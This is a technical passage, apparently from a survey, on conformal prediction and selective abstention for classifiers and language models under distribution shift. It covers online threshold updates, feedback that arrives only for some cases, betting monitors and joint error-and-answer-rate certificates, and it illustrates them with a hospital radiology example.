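All of these methods target the miss rate over all patients. The method in *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) instead targets the error rate among selected cases, which is the selective risk if the selected cases are those with a single answer. In the paper's two-answer experiment, this method kept selective risk close to the 10% target, while adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps left it well above the target.

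The main change is that the threshold moves only when the system issues a report. The telescoping sum then runs over reports instead of patients, so it limits selective risk directly. The steps also shrink as reports accumulate, which lets each report's probability of error approach the target when the data are stable.

In a constant-step version with the earlier numbers, the system gives 23 wrong reports at the site where every finite threshold misses the target. The working level then falls below 0 and the system stops acting. It never starts again, because a referral no longer raises the level. At the second hospital, where 30% of the reports are wrong at any cut-off, the level falls by 0.001 per report on average. The system stops after roughly 100 reports, about 30 of them wrong, whereas the ordinary update would keep issuing reports with the same 30% error rate. Complete abstention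 is correct at both sites because no cut-off on these scores can reduce selective risk to 10%.

Selective risk can now exceed the target by at most 20.9 divided by the number of reports, so it could be as high as 31% after 100 reports and 14% after 500. A system that acts on one patient in five would need 2,500 patients to reach 500 reports. If it stops after 23 reports, it could have been wrong every time it acted and still be within the bound.

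Stopping for good is a mistake if the cause was temporary, such as a scanner fault that lasted a day. If the hospital also learns the diagnoses of referred patients, it can check the answers the system would have reported and restart it once they are good enough. An unlucky run of cases can also stop a system at a site where it works well. Humbert and colleagues' convergence result for rules of this kind, where the threshold decides whether the system acts, allows for some probability of failure, which they show is unavoidable.

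### A language model whose prompts keep changing

For a language model, a new group of users or a new topic can have the same effect as a new site. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines the online update with similarity weights. For multiple-choice questions, its risk score is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Before each prompt, the method uses past risks to set an upper limit that the new risk should exceed only 10% of the time. It gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the new one, and uses the most recent prompts if none are similar. When the limit is above 0.5, the system intervenes, for example by abstaining or asking for a review.

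The bound from Gibbs and Candès provably holds for PromptShift-CRC whatever the weights are, so long-run coverage can't show whether the weights help. The evaluation therefore also measured how often the risk exceeded the limit just after a shift. On synthetic streams with abrupt changes, a fixed limit had 33% coverage, while every method with the online update was within 2 points of 90%. Removing the update from PromptShift-CRC raised the share of violations just after a shift from 9.0% to 21.4%.

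The weights made little difference. An unweighted method with a short memory had 8.8% violations after a shift, and Gibbs and Candès's mixture of step sizes had 7.9%. The pattern was similar when GPT-2, a small language model, continued 4,000 prompts and a classifier rated the results for toxicity. A fixed limit had 14.4% violations after a shift, PromptShift-CRC had 9.5% and the short-memory method had 10.0%. Opoku and Banahene conclude that their method's main advantage is that nobody has to choose how much of the past to use. It performed about as well as a middling choice and never as badly as the worst one.

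They also tested the methods on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, using a small open model from 2024 that answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. The questions arrived in blocks by broad subject area. Every online method met the coverage target, but all the methods, including the fixed limit, intervened on at least 99.9% of the questions. The base risk was 39.5%, so a method that abstained only on wrong answers could reach a selective risk of 10% by abstaining on 33% of the questions.

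The fixed limit did the same, so the online update was not the cause. In every subject area, the riskiest tenth of the answers had risks of at least 0.955, so an upper limit that holds for 90% of questions had to be close to 1. The limit also depends on past prompts and not on the model's confidence in its current answer, so within a subject area it was nearly the same for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. The rule therefore had almost no basis for choosing which answers to hold back.

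## What if outcomes are seen for only some inputs?

An online update depends on whether each prediction set missed the true answer, but few operators can check this for every input. If the system reports "no pneumonia" and nobody looks at the image again, the hospital may never discover a mistake. If the system refers the image to a radiologist, the radiologist's diagnosis provides a label. This is *referral-only feedback*. A chatbot often has the opposite, *action-only feedback*, because users can rate the answers they receive but not the ones the chatbot withholds. In both cases, the threshold determines which outcomes the system sees, and the system then uses those outcomes to adjust the threshold.

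### Which way the threshold drifts

For every 1,000 patients, the system at the first hospital reports a diagnosis for 800 and gets 100 of them wrong. It refers the other 200, whose prediction sets contain both diagnoses. The miss rate is exactly 10%, so the threshold should stay where it is. The table adds up the steps of adaptive conformal inference for these patients (−0.0045 for a miss, +0.0005 for a hit), with the threshold held fixed until the end.

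| Outcomes the hospital learns | Hits | Misses | Change in working level | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 900 | 100 | 0 | None |
| Only the 800 reports | 700 | 100 | −0.10 | Higher threshold, more referrals |
| Only the 200 referrals | 200 | 0 | +0.10 | Lower threshold, fewer referrals |

Referral-only feedback is the more dangerous kind here. A set with both diagnoses always includes the correct one, so the update never registers a mistake and keeps loosening the threshold. All the real mistakes are in reports that nobody checks.

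The drift reverses if the hospital instead compares the radiologist's diagnosis of each referral with the classifier's top diagnosis. The top diagnosis is wrong for 150 of these 1,000 patients, including 50 of the 200 referrals. The hospital therefore finds an error rate of 25% among referrals, twice the selective risk of the reports. An update based on that figure would tighten the threshold without good reason.

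With action-only feedback, the 800 reports are the right sample for estimating selective risk at the current threshold, which is why Humbert and colleagues move their threshold only after a report. The hospital can also calculate the error rate for a stricter threshold from existing records, because that threshold would let through a subset of the same 800 patients. It can't do this for a looser threshold, which would let through additional patients whose outcomes it doesn't have. The system can therefore learn that it should act less often, but not that it could safely act more often.

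Learning theorists call this *apple tasting*, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite into it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines it as a setting where the learner predicts 0 or 1 and gets feedback only after predicting 1. In this setting, a system that has stopped acting gets no feedback. Humbert and colleagues suggest restarting such a system with all the data collected so far, but those data would contain no outcomes from after it stopped.

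### An obstruction, and what its proof assumes

Kotte argues that action-only feedback rules out the strong guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk so far is at or below α after every input. According to Kotte's proposition, an adversary who can shift the data arbitrarily can make any procedure that ever acts break this guarantee.

The proof starts from the fact that the system has to decide whether to act before it learns the outcome, so its first answer could be wrong. It would then have made one error in one action, which is a selective risk of 100%, and it can only be sure of avoiding this by never acting.

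The argument relies on a strong guarantee, which must hold from the first action, with no allowance for early errors, and at every conceivable site, including one where the model is always wrong. The stated conclusion is also slightly too strong. The proof produces a violation only as often as the system acts at all, so a procedure could still act with probability up to δ. With δ = 10%, a system that no hospital would want could meet the guarantee by making one random choice at the start, with a 10% chance of answering every input and a 90% chance of answering none.

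More seriously, the proof never uses the restriction on feedback. Suppose a radiologist checks every patient, and the same adversary makes the classifier right until the system first acts, then wrong on that patient. Selective risk is again 100%, even with the full feedback that Kotte concludes is the solution. Full feedback does help at a site where the model is wrong from the start, because the errors can be detected before the system acts, whereas with action-only feedback they can be detected only after the system gives wrong answers.

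Weaker guarantees are still possible if they allow some early errors. The update from Humbert and colleagues has such a guarantee, as does a method that treats choosing the threshold as a gambling problem.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines and sees only the payoff of the one played. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) treats each of 1,000 candidate cut-offs as a machine. Its score measures confidence, so the direction is reversed and the system answers when the score reaches the cut-off. For each question, the paper's method, ExAUL, does the following:

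1. It draws a cut-off at random, favouring those with low estimated losses.
2. It answers if its confidence reaches the cut-off, and otherwise replies "I don't know".
3. If it answered, the user's rating gives the loss for every cut-off at or below its confidence, because each of them would have produced the same answer. If it abstained, it knows the loss for every cut-off above its confidence, because every abstention costs the same.
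4. It divides each loss by the probability of having obtained it, plus a small constant, and reduces the weight of cut-offs with high losses.

The random draw lets the system keep learning about looser cut-offs. Even when strict cut-offs have most of the weight, the system occasionally draws a loose one and gives a doubtful answer. If only 5% of draws would have produced that answer, the system counts its rating about 20 times. The drawback is that the system occasionally gives an answer it would otherwise have withheld.

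With a 10% target and a stream of 30,000 questions, the loss is 0 for a right answer, about 0.11 for an abstention and about 0.99 for a wrong answer. The regret against the best fixed cut-off grows no faster than √(T ln H) for T questions and H cut-offs, which is the same order as with full feedback. If ratings were not shared in step 3, the bound would be larger by a factor of √H, or about 32.

The proof turns this into a limit on selective risk by using the fact that one of the cut-offs always abstains. If regret is low, the system's total loss can't be much higher than the loss from abstaining every time. Since an abstention adds about a tenth as much loss as a wrong answer, the share of answers that are wrong can't be much more than a tenth. The limit takes many questions to become useful. If the system answers half the questions and the target is 10%, the limit at 90% confidence is 90%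 after 1,000 questions and 20% after 60,000.

Lee, Jung and Park tested ExAUL on 60,000-question streams that combined TriviaQA with Natural Questions, a harder collection of questions typed into Google. Some streams mixed the two throughout, and others switched once from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The table shows selective risk over the whole stream, with a 10% target.

| Stream | Model | 20% Natural Questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
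|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Mixed throughout | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| One switch | GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| One switch | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

Most of these figures are close to the target, but the separate figures for each source are not. Selective risk was about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, regardless of the proportions in which the two were mixed. If each source were a site, users at the harder one would get about twice the target error rate, and the overall average would not show this because the easier site's low rate would offset it. Lee, Jung and Park acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the whole stream.

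The ratings add some uncertainty. They came from a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with human annotators on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. The 8.3% disagreement rate is almost as large as the target error rate.

Some systems return a set of answers and get feedback only on whether the set contained the right one. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) also uses a bandit method for this setting. The method needs the cost of the chosen set but not the true answer.

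### Auditing a known share of cases

A hospital that gets feedback only on referrals can correct the bias by having a radiologist check a random sample of the system's reports. If the radiologist checks 5% of the 800 reports, those 40 will contain about 5 misses and 35 hits. Counting each checked report 20 times gives 100 misses and 700 hits. Adding the 200 referrals, counted once each, brings the total to 1,000 cases and recovers the true miss rate of 10%.

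Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, build this weighting into an online update that they call intermittent quantile tracking. If the label for input t arrives with probability pₜ, the method sets

thresholdₜ₊₁ = thresholdₜ + (γ/pₜ)(errorₜ − α)

when the label arrives, and otherwise leaves the threshold alone. The rare labels move the threshold further, so on average it moves as it would if every label arrived.

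The threshold becomes more erratic when only some outcomes are seen. With γ = 0.005 and a 5% audit, a single audited miss raises the threshold by 0.09, for example from 0.74 to 0.83. Zhao and colleagues state a limit on the long-run miss rate that applies to every run, but it can hold only on average over which labels arrive. If each label has a 10% chance of arriving, the chance of seeing none in 20 cases is 12%, and the system could miss on all 20 without correcting its threshold.

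The weights also have to be correct. If a report has no chance of being checked, pₜ = 0 and no weight can make up for the missing outcome. The chance of a check must not depend on whether the answer is wrong. If radiologists mostly reopen reports that look suspicious, the audited sample contains too many misses and the threshold ends up too high.

### A robot whose teacher changes strategy

Zhao and colleagues use this update in ConformalDAgger, a method for robots that learn by imitating a human expert. The robot predicts its next action and puts an interval around it. When the interval is wide, the robot asks the expert what to do and uses the expert's action as the label. Afterwards the robot retrains on the actions it collected.

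In a simulation, a robot had to carry a cup to the expert's preferred spot, and the expert switched to a different spot in the fifth of 15 training rounds. The expert controlled about 20% of the steps before the switch and about 60% in the round with the switch, compared with about 30% in that round for EnsembleDAgger, an older method that asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. The simulation made the expert step in at random on a fifth of all steps, which accounts for the 20%. The robot therefore asked for almost no help before the switch and, by a rough calculation, asked for help on about half of the steps in the round with the switch.

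Zhao and colleagues then taught a robot arm with seven joints to wipe a line off a whiteboard. The expert had demonstrated straight strokes but then switched to a zigzag. After the switch, the arm itself requested human control for a total of about 35 time steps. It asked less often when the expert kept to straight strokes, and in one illustrated run it never asked. After retraining, the arm produced a clearer zigzag than it did with EnsembleDAgger.

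The random interventions were essential because the arm asked for help only when its interval was wider than a fixed limit, and the interval could widen only after an expert action had contradicted a prediction. Without unrequested corrections, a confident robot could not have detected the change in the expert. ConformalDAgger's advantage over EnsembleDAgger was specific to such changes. When the simulated robot started from a new position instead, which is closer to a move to a new site, the two methods did about equally well.

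### When the system can either ask or answer

Sometimes nobody can check an answer after the system has given it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either returns a prediction set or asks for the true answer, but never both. Their method asks at random, including about inputs where the model is confident. In the hospital, this would mean referring a few patients whom the system would otherwise have diagnosed. Each true answer shows how every candidate threshold would have performed on that input, and the method weights it by the inverse of the probability of asking.

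For a stream of T inputs, the method asks about a share T^(−1/3), which is 5% of 8,000 inputs or 1% of a million. With m candidate thresholds, and with every question counted as a miss, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where the user chooses β. For β = 90% and 32 thresholds, this guarantees 66% coverage over 8,000 inputs and 85% over a million. The guarantee assumes that nobody adapts the data to the system's choices. Choosing more cleverly which inputs to ask about can't improve it in the worst case, as Skalse and colleagues also prove.

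They tested the method on a small classifier that labels prompts to a language model as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary prompts and 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. With β = 75% and 64 thresholds, coverage on the rewritten prompts was 72.1%, and the average set held 2.99 of the 14 labels. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the gap was modest given that the tested method used labels for only 5% of prompts. The average set size doesn't show how many sets held a single label, so we don't know how often a system that acts only on single labels would answer.

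### Waiting until the evidence is strong enough

A more cautious system can abstain on everything at first, compare its withheld answers with the true ones, and act only once its record is good enough. If the system checks its record after every outcome, a statistical test designed for a fixed sample size isn't valid, because a bad threshold gets many chances to pass by luck. A test based on a betting process remains valid under this repeated checking.

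The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that each answer will be right, at odds that would be fair if 10% of answers were wrong. With the largest bet that Kotte allows in a test of this kind, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If every answer has at least a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected wealth never grows. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 1/δ would profit on average, which is impossible when the expected wealth never grows. For δ = 10%, the wealth has to reach 10, which takes 48 right answers in a row. One wrong answer cancels the gains from about 12 right ones.

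Reaching 10 is strong evidence that at least some past answers had an error rate below 10%, but if the data can shift, it doesn't prove anything about the next answer's error rate.

The monitor can also bet that answers will be wrong, which requires outcomes only for the cases where the system acts. Suppose its wealth starts at 1, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1.9 and each right one by 0.9. Four wrong answers at the start then take it past 10. An alarm set to go off at 10 has at most a 10% chance of ever doing so if every answer has an error rate of 10% or less. But the alarm goes off only after the system has given wrong answers, and Kotte's action-only monitor exceeded the risk target on 14 of 16 transfers between datasets.

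Kotte's full-feedback monitor kept the error rate at or below the 10% target in all 16 transfers. For each candidate confidence cut-off, it tracks every input that would pass, whether or not the system acts, and calculates an upper limit on the error rate that is valid at all times. The system acts only when at least one cut-off has a limit at or below the target. Base risk was at least 40% in these transfers, so the minimum abstention rate needed to meet the target ranged from 33% to 83%. The monitor met it by abstaining on nearly every input, with an average abstention rate that rounded to 100%.

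Kotte also reports that an online update failed on 14 of the 16 transfers. The update rule printed in the paper lowers the confidence cut-off after an error, which lets more answers through. In one transfer, the system answered 99% of inputs and had an average loss of 53%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against online updating.

The monitor did answer on streams where the target was within reach.

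| Stream and model | Target | Answer rate | Average loss on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into a fixed format, Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 65% | 0% |
| Finding names in news text, Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 97% | 26% |
| Finding names in news text, Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 96% | 24% |

The first model made essentially no errors, so its minimum abstention was zero, but the monitor still withheld 212 of 600 answers (35%). Kotte's formula requires 212 consecutive right answers before any cut-off can qualify at a 10% target, so all of these abstentions came from waiting for a cut-off to qualify. At a 5% target, the wait would be 765 answers. On a fourth stream, an 8-billion-parameter model moved from news text to social media with a 40% target. The monitor abstained on 44% of those inputs, when the minimum was about 6%.

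The monitor's guarantee also covers a different average from selective risk. Suppose the system observes 212 right answers, acts for the first time on patient 213 and is wrong. Its selective risk is 100%, but the monitor's average is 1 in 213. This is why the monitor's guarantee can be valid even though the adversary in Kotte's proof can defeat the monitor. A long record makes the problem worse. After 1,000 right answers, a sudden change that makes every answer wrong would lead to 61 wrong reports before a single cut-off stopped qualifying. An operator can avoid carrying over such a record by restarting the monitor at each new site, but then has to wait again each time.

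Full feedback means that someone establishes the true answer for every input, including those the system handles itself. In the data-extraction test, this took 600 labels to release 388 answers, and in the 16 transfers it took a label for every input and released almost none. Full feedback takes little work where a program can check the output or later events reveal the truth. At a hospital, the waiting period adds no work, because radiologists diagnose every referred patient anyway. From the first report onward, however, a radiologist would also have to read each image the system reports on, so the system would save no reading time. Checking a random 5% of reports would preserve most of the time saved but delay the alarm. If every report were wrong from the start, the hospital would need about 80 reports, on average, to find the four errors that trigger the alarm.

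## Can errors and abstentions both be limited at a new site?

Kotte's full-feedback monitor met its error target in all 16 transfers, but only by abstaining on almost every case. Any guarantee about errors alone can be met this way, because a system that refers every patient makes no errors. The second hospital installed its classifier to save radiologists' time, so it needs limits on both errors and abstentions. It might require that at most 10% of the system's reports are wrong and that the system reports on at least 45% of patients.

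Limits on both errors and abstentions can be guaranteed when calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) bounds the selective risk, the answer rate and the system's overall usefulness together, even if the operator picks the thresholds after seeing the calibration data. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies what this guarantee requires at a new site under covariate shift. Its method either certifies a threshold for both errors and abstentions or certifies nothing.

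### How the joint certificate works

The operator has n labelled examples from the old site and m unlabelled inputs from the new one. Before looking at any of them, the operator fixes the target error α, the required answer rate β, a list of candidate thresholds and the maximum allowed probability δ of issuing a false certificate. The method assumes that no input is more than B times as common at the new site as at the old one.

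Each candidate threshold has to pass two tests:

1. **Selective risk.** Each old case on which the system would act counts as −α if the answer is right and 1 − α if it is wrong, multiplied by its likelihood-ratio weight. With a 10% target, nine right answers (−0.1 each) balance one wrong answer (+0.9), so selective risk is within the target exactly when the average is zero or less. The threshold passes if an upper confidence limit on this average is below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the weights.
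2. **Answer rate.** The method counts the new inputs on which the system would act. The threshold passes if a lower confidence limit on their share is at least β.

If several thresholds pass, the method picks the one with the highest lower limit on the answer rate. If none passes, it selects none and reports which test failed.

### The highest answer rate a site allows

Some required answer rates are out of reach however much data the operator has. Suppose we line up the new site's inputs from the lowest probability of error to the highest, and write η(u) for the probability at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1. After the system has answered a share c of the inputs, its unused error allowance is

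φ(c) = αc − ∫₀ᶜ η(u) du.

The *frontier* β* is the largest c at which φ(c) is still zero or more.

In the earlier example of 400 clear images and 600 blurry ones, the classifier is always right about the clear images and right about half of the blurry ones. With a 10% target, the allowance grows to 0.04 over the clear images. Answering each further 1% of patients, whose images are blurry, uses up 0.004 of the allowance, so it runs out at an answer rate of 50%, the limit found earlier. If the hospital requires an answer rate of 60%, a method whose guarantee holds must refuse with probability at least 1 − δ.

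### What each promise costs

Below the frontier, the difficulty depends on the slack s = β* − β, the distance between what the site allows and what the operator requires. The smallest slack that a method can certify is roughly

s ≈ (1/κ)√(β/n) + √(β/m) + ρ/κ.

Here κ is the amount by which the error probability just inside the frontier exceeds the target. At this hospital, κ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The allowance for errors in the estimated weights on the inputs that the system answers is ρ, which is zero if the operator knows the weights. The formula omits constants and logarithms, so it shows how the required number of examples grows but not exactly how many to collect.

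With known weights, the number of labelled examples needed grows as β/(κs)² and the number of unlabelled examples as β/s², where s is the slack. For a required answer rate of 45%, the slack is 0.05, and these expressions give about 1,100 labelled and 180 unlabelled examples. Raising the required rate to 49% cuts the slack to 0.01 and increases the numbers to about 31,000 and 4,900. In one family of simulations, Liu and colleagues found that the number of labels grew as the slack to the power −2.002, almost exactly the predicted −2.

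The system uses only the input to decide whether to act, so counting its actions at the new site requires only inputs from that site. Counting its errors also requires labels, which only the old site has.

The proof that both kinds of data are necessary compares nearly identical sites. Suppose two hospitals receive the same images, but at one the classifier errs slightly more often on images it would answer. Only labels can distinguish the hospitals. Now suppose the classifier's error probability for each image is the same at both hospitals, but one has slightly fewer easy images. The old labels are then identical, and only new images can reveal the difference. In both comparisons, one hospital can meet the limits on both errors and abstentions and the other can't, so a method without enough of the right data has to refuse even where both limits can be met.

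The effective sample size of the whole calibration set was a poor predictor of how many labels the method needed. Across 640 simulated settings, the two had a rank correlation of only 0.026, compared with 0.936 for a similar measure restricted to the inputs that the system answers. A few very large weights do little harm if they belong to patients the system refers anyway. This evidence comes mainly from one family of simulations, and a second gave less clear results.

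### Why a limit on the weights is not enough

Suppose the operator knows only that no weight exceeds B, where B is at least 2. Liu and colleagues prove that no amount of data is then enough to certify every site that could comfortably meet both promises. The proof sets the target error and the required answer rate at 50% each.

It divides part of the input range into many narrow pairs of groups. In one version, the classifier is wrong on 75% of the inputs in one group of each pair and 25% in the other. The two groups are equally common at the old site, but at the new site one is three times as common as the other. If the easier group is more common in every pair, one threshold answers 56% of all inputs with a selective risk of 42%. If the harder group is more common in every pair, the same threshold has a selective risk of 56%, and no other threshold meets both promises.

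Labels from the old site show which group in a pair is harder, and inputs from the new site show which is more common. The operator needs both kinds of data from the same pair to learn whether the harder groups are also the more common ones. For any n and m, a site can have so many pairs that almost none has both kinds of data. The good site and the bad site then look nearly the same, so a method that rarely certifies the bad one must refuse the good one at least half the time.

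The implementable certificate avoids this by assuming more. The operator divides the inputs into K groups in advance, such as age bands, and assumes that the weight is constant within each group. The second hospital may then have more elderly patients, but they must be a fair sample of the kind the first hospital treats. When Liu and colleagues simulated violations of this assumption, the method certified thresholds that broke the promised limits, and its output didn't reveal the problem.

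### The audit of 1,024 simulated settings

Liu and colleagues ran six methods in 1,024 simulated settings covering four strengths of shift, usually with 1,000 runs per setting. They counted a certificate as false if the method exceeded either the limit on errors or the limit on abstentions.

| Method | Settings with a certificate | False certificates | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
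|---|---|---|---|
| Joint certificate, true weights | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint certificate, estimated weights | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk certificate without a required answer rate | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |
| Worst-case baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every guarantee issued by the two joint certificates held, and the worst-case baseline issued none. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage, so its failures here don't contradict that guarantee. The implementable certificate issued no guarantee in 1,016 settings, including at least 575 where the version with true weights showed that certification was possible.

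Most of that gap comes from needing more data. In one setting, the version with true weights certified every time with 16,384 examples, while the implementable version needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in some other details, so estimating the weights accounts for at most a factor of 64. Using more groups makes the assumption about constant weights more plausible but requires more data. With about a million examples, the method certified every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16. In a separate test with four groups and plenty of data, it issued 16,297 certificates, all true.

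### A refusal on real questions

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a real shift. They calibrated on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, and moved to NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. They required a selective risk of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 60%. The method refused in all 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

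They then used NewsQA labels, which the method had not seen, to estimate the frontier. At a 10% target, Llama could answer about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even at a 20% target, DeepSeek could answer only about 53%. The refusals were therefore right, and more calibration data would not have changed them. Taking the estimates at face value produced a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and all of them were false, with a selective risk of 28%.

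However, a correct refusal to certify is weak evidence for this method, because it also refused in 99% of the simulated settings. A stronger test would be a real site where errors and abstentions can both be limited and the method certifies both limits.

### Guarantees for arbitrary shifts

An older line of learning theory limits both errors and abstentions without bounding the weights. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow the new inputs to come from any distribution, or even from an adversary. But they assume that the labels have no noise and that the same function of the input gives the true answer at both sites. This function must belong to a known class with VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible the class is. The class of linear classifiers with nine input variables has d = 10.

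The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from the old site, then receives n unlabelled inputs from the new one. It searches the classifier class for another member that agrees with h on all the old examples but disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. The true function always agrees with h on the old examples, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining new inputs, the true function would meet both conditions and the search would continue.

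With probability at least 1 − δ, the overall error rate at the new site is at most 2ε and the abstention rate at the *old* site is at most ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10 and 95% confidence, 100,000 examples of each kind limit errors to about 20% and abstentions to about 10%. A million of each lower the limits to about 7% and 3%.

No method can guarantee a low abstention rate at every new site, because a site may have nothing in common with the old one. The abstention rate at the new site can exceed the rate at the old site by at most the total variation distance between the two sites' input distributions. For the earlier shift from 20% to 60% elderly patients, that distance is 0.40, so the upper bound on the share of new patients the system refers is about 43%, even with a million examples.

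Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is the best possible for this combination of limits. With noisy labels, if even the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, so 1% noise can lead to a total of about 10%, up to a constant. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, reduce the computation needed by showing that a learner that tolerates one-sided label noise is enough.

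The rate improves if the operator puts a price on abstention instead of limiting it separately. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for an error and a smaller fixed cost c for an abstention. (OOD stands for out of distribution.) Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the old labels and chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst loss that any of them could imply. The expected loss per input is then at most

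c × TV + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where TV is the total variation distance. Suppose a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the distance is 0.08, d = 10 and n = 100,000. The bound is about 0.02, which allows about 20 errors per 1,000 patients with no referrals, or 98 referrals with no errors.

A refined bound replaces TV with the share of new inputs in excess of k times their old frequency, and multiplies the other term by k. At the hospital with 60% elderly patients, no age group exceeds three times its old frequency, so setting k = 3 makes the distance term zero and lowers the bound from 0.084 to 0.011. The system therefore needn't refer elderly patients merely because there are more of them.

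| Result | Main assumptions | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | Noise-free labels from a known class; any shift in the inputs | Overall error rate at the new site and abstention at the old site |
| Abstention at a fixed cost | The same | Combined cost of errors and abstentions at the new site |
| *Certify or Refuse* | Bounded weights, constant within known groups; labels may be noisy | Selective risk and answer rate at the new site, or no certificate |

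Neither set of assumptions suits a hospital well. Radiologists disagree about images, which breaks the noise-free assumption, and the VC dimension of a large neural network can be in the millions, which makes the bounds useless at realistic sample sizes. Rejectron, the algorithm from Goldwasser and colleagues, does have one practical advantage over a fixed threshold because it examines the new inputs together. If an adversary finds one image that the classifier misreads with high confidence and submits it a thousand times, a fixed threshold accepts every copy, while Rejectron can reject the whole cluster.

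### A benchmark scored site by site

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested abstention in small language models that choose from a list of options. They used Learn then Test to set thresholds on familiar tasks, then tested the models in nine shifted environments, with three training runs each. They claim no guarantee for unseen shifts. With a 10% error target, a 4-billion-parameter model using Learn then Test answered 60% of the shifted inputs and exceeded the target in 6 of 27 tests. With split conformal prediction, it answered 74% and exceeded the target in 9. With a 5% target, the model using Learn then Test never exceeded the target but answered only 1.4% of inputs, a result that Saeed and colleagues call vacuous.

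Outcomes vary widely around the averages. The next table combines the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in six of the environments with its answers in simulated streams, where an alarm could trigger a stricter threshold. The minimum and excess abstention figures are for a 10% target. They are approximate because the accuracies are averages over three training runs, while the answers come from one.

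| Environment | Base risk | Minimum abstention | Actual abstention | Excess abstention | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank queries, 77 types | 44% | 37% | 100% | 63 points | No answers |
| Financial news, 20 topics | 41% | 34% | 100% | 66 points | No answers |
| Requests that may fit no option | 14% | 4% | 100% | 96 points | No answers |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 29% | 21% | 41% | 20 points | 12.5% |
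| News with very uneven topics | 13% | 3% | 14% | 11 points | 5.5% |
| A near-duplicate option added | 11% | 1% | 21% | 20 points | 3.1% |

The system abstained on every request in the third row, although the model's top answer was right 86% of the time. On the exam questions, it abstained about twice as often as the minimum and still missed the target. An operator who saw only the average answer rate would not notice either problem.

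Local labels fixed one of these failures. Saeed and colleagues trained the model on examples from several of the new environments and set a separate threshold for each from 160 local labels. The model then answered 67% of the requests in the third row with a selective risk of 3.5%, but it still answered none of the bank queries. On financial news, it answered only 22 of 300 inputs and got 6 wrong.

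The evidence shows how unevenly a threshold can perform, but it does not establish that this system is safer than simpler ones. The 27 tests reuse the same questions, and sending unfamiliar inputs to a stricter threshold barely changed the number of violations.

### What to report for each site

A report on any abstention method should give four numbers for every site:

- **Selective risk**, with the number of answers behind it. Six errors in 22 answers is 27%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 50%. If the system gave no answers, the entry should be blank instead of zero. Saeed and colleagues enter zero in such cases. Across all nine environments in the stream test, that gives an average selective risk of 4.0%, compared with 6.0% for the six environments where the system answered.
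- **Answer rate**, next to the rate the operator requires. A site with no answers can't violate an error target, so a count of violations means little without it.
- **Share of full sets**, for methods that produce prediction sets. A set with 3 of 14 possible labels and a set with all 14 both lead to an abstention, but only the smaller one helps the person who takes over. Full sets also prop up coverage. If coverage is 90% and 60% of the sets are full, the other sets miss the true answer a quarter of the time.
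- **Excess abstention**, which shows how much of the abstention the site's base risk doesn't explain. A large excess can come from a threshold that is too strict or from a score that ranks cases badly. For the smaller model in the same study, even the 5% most confident answers on bank queries and financial news were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so a new threshold would not have helped.

The first three can come from the system's records and a check of its answers. Measuring excess abstention also requires a random sample of the inputs the system declined, with the true answer and the answer the system would have given for each.

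## How do robots and world-model agents use these thresholds in unfamiliar environments?

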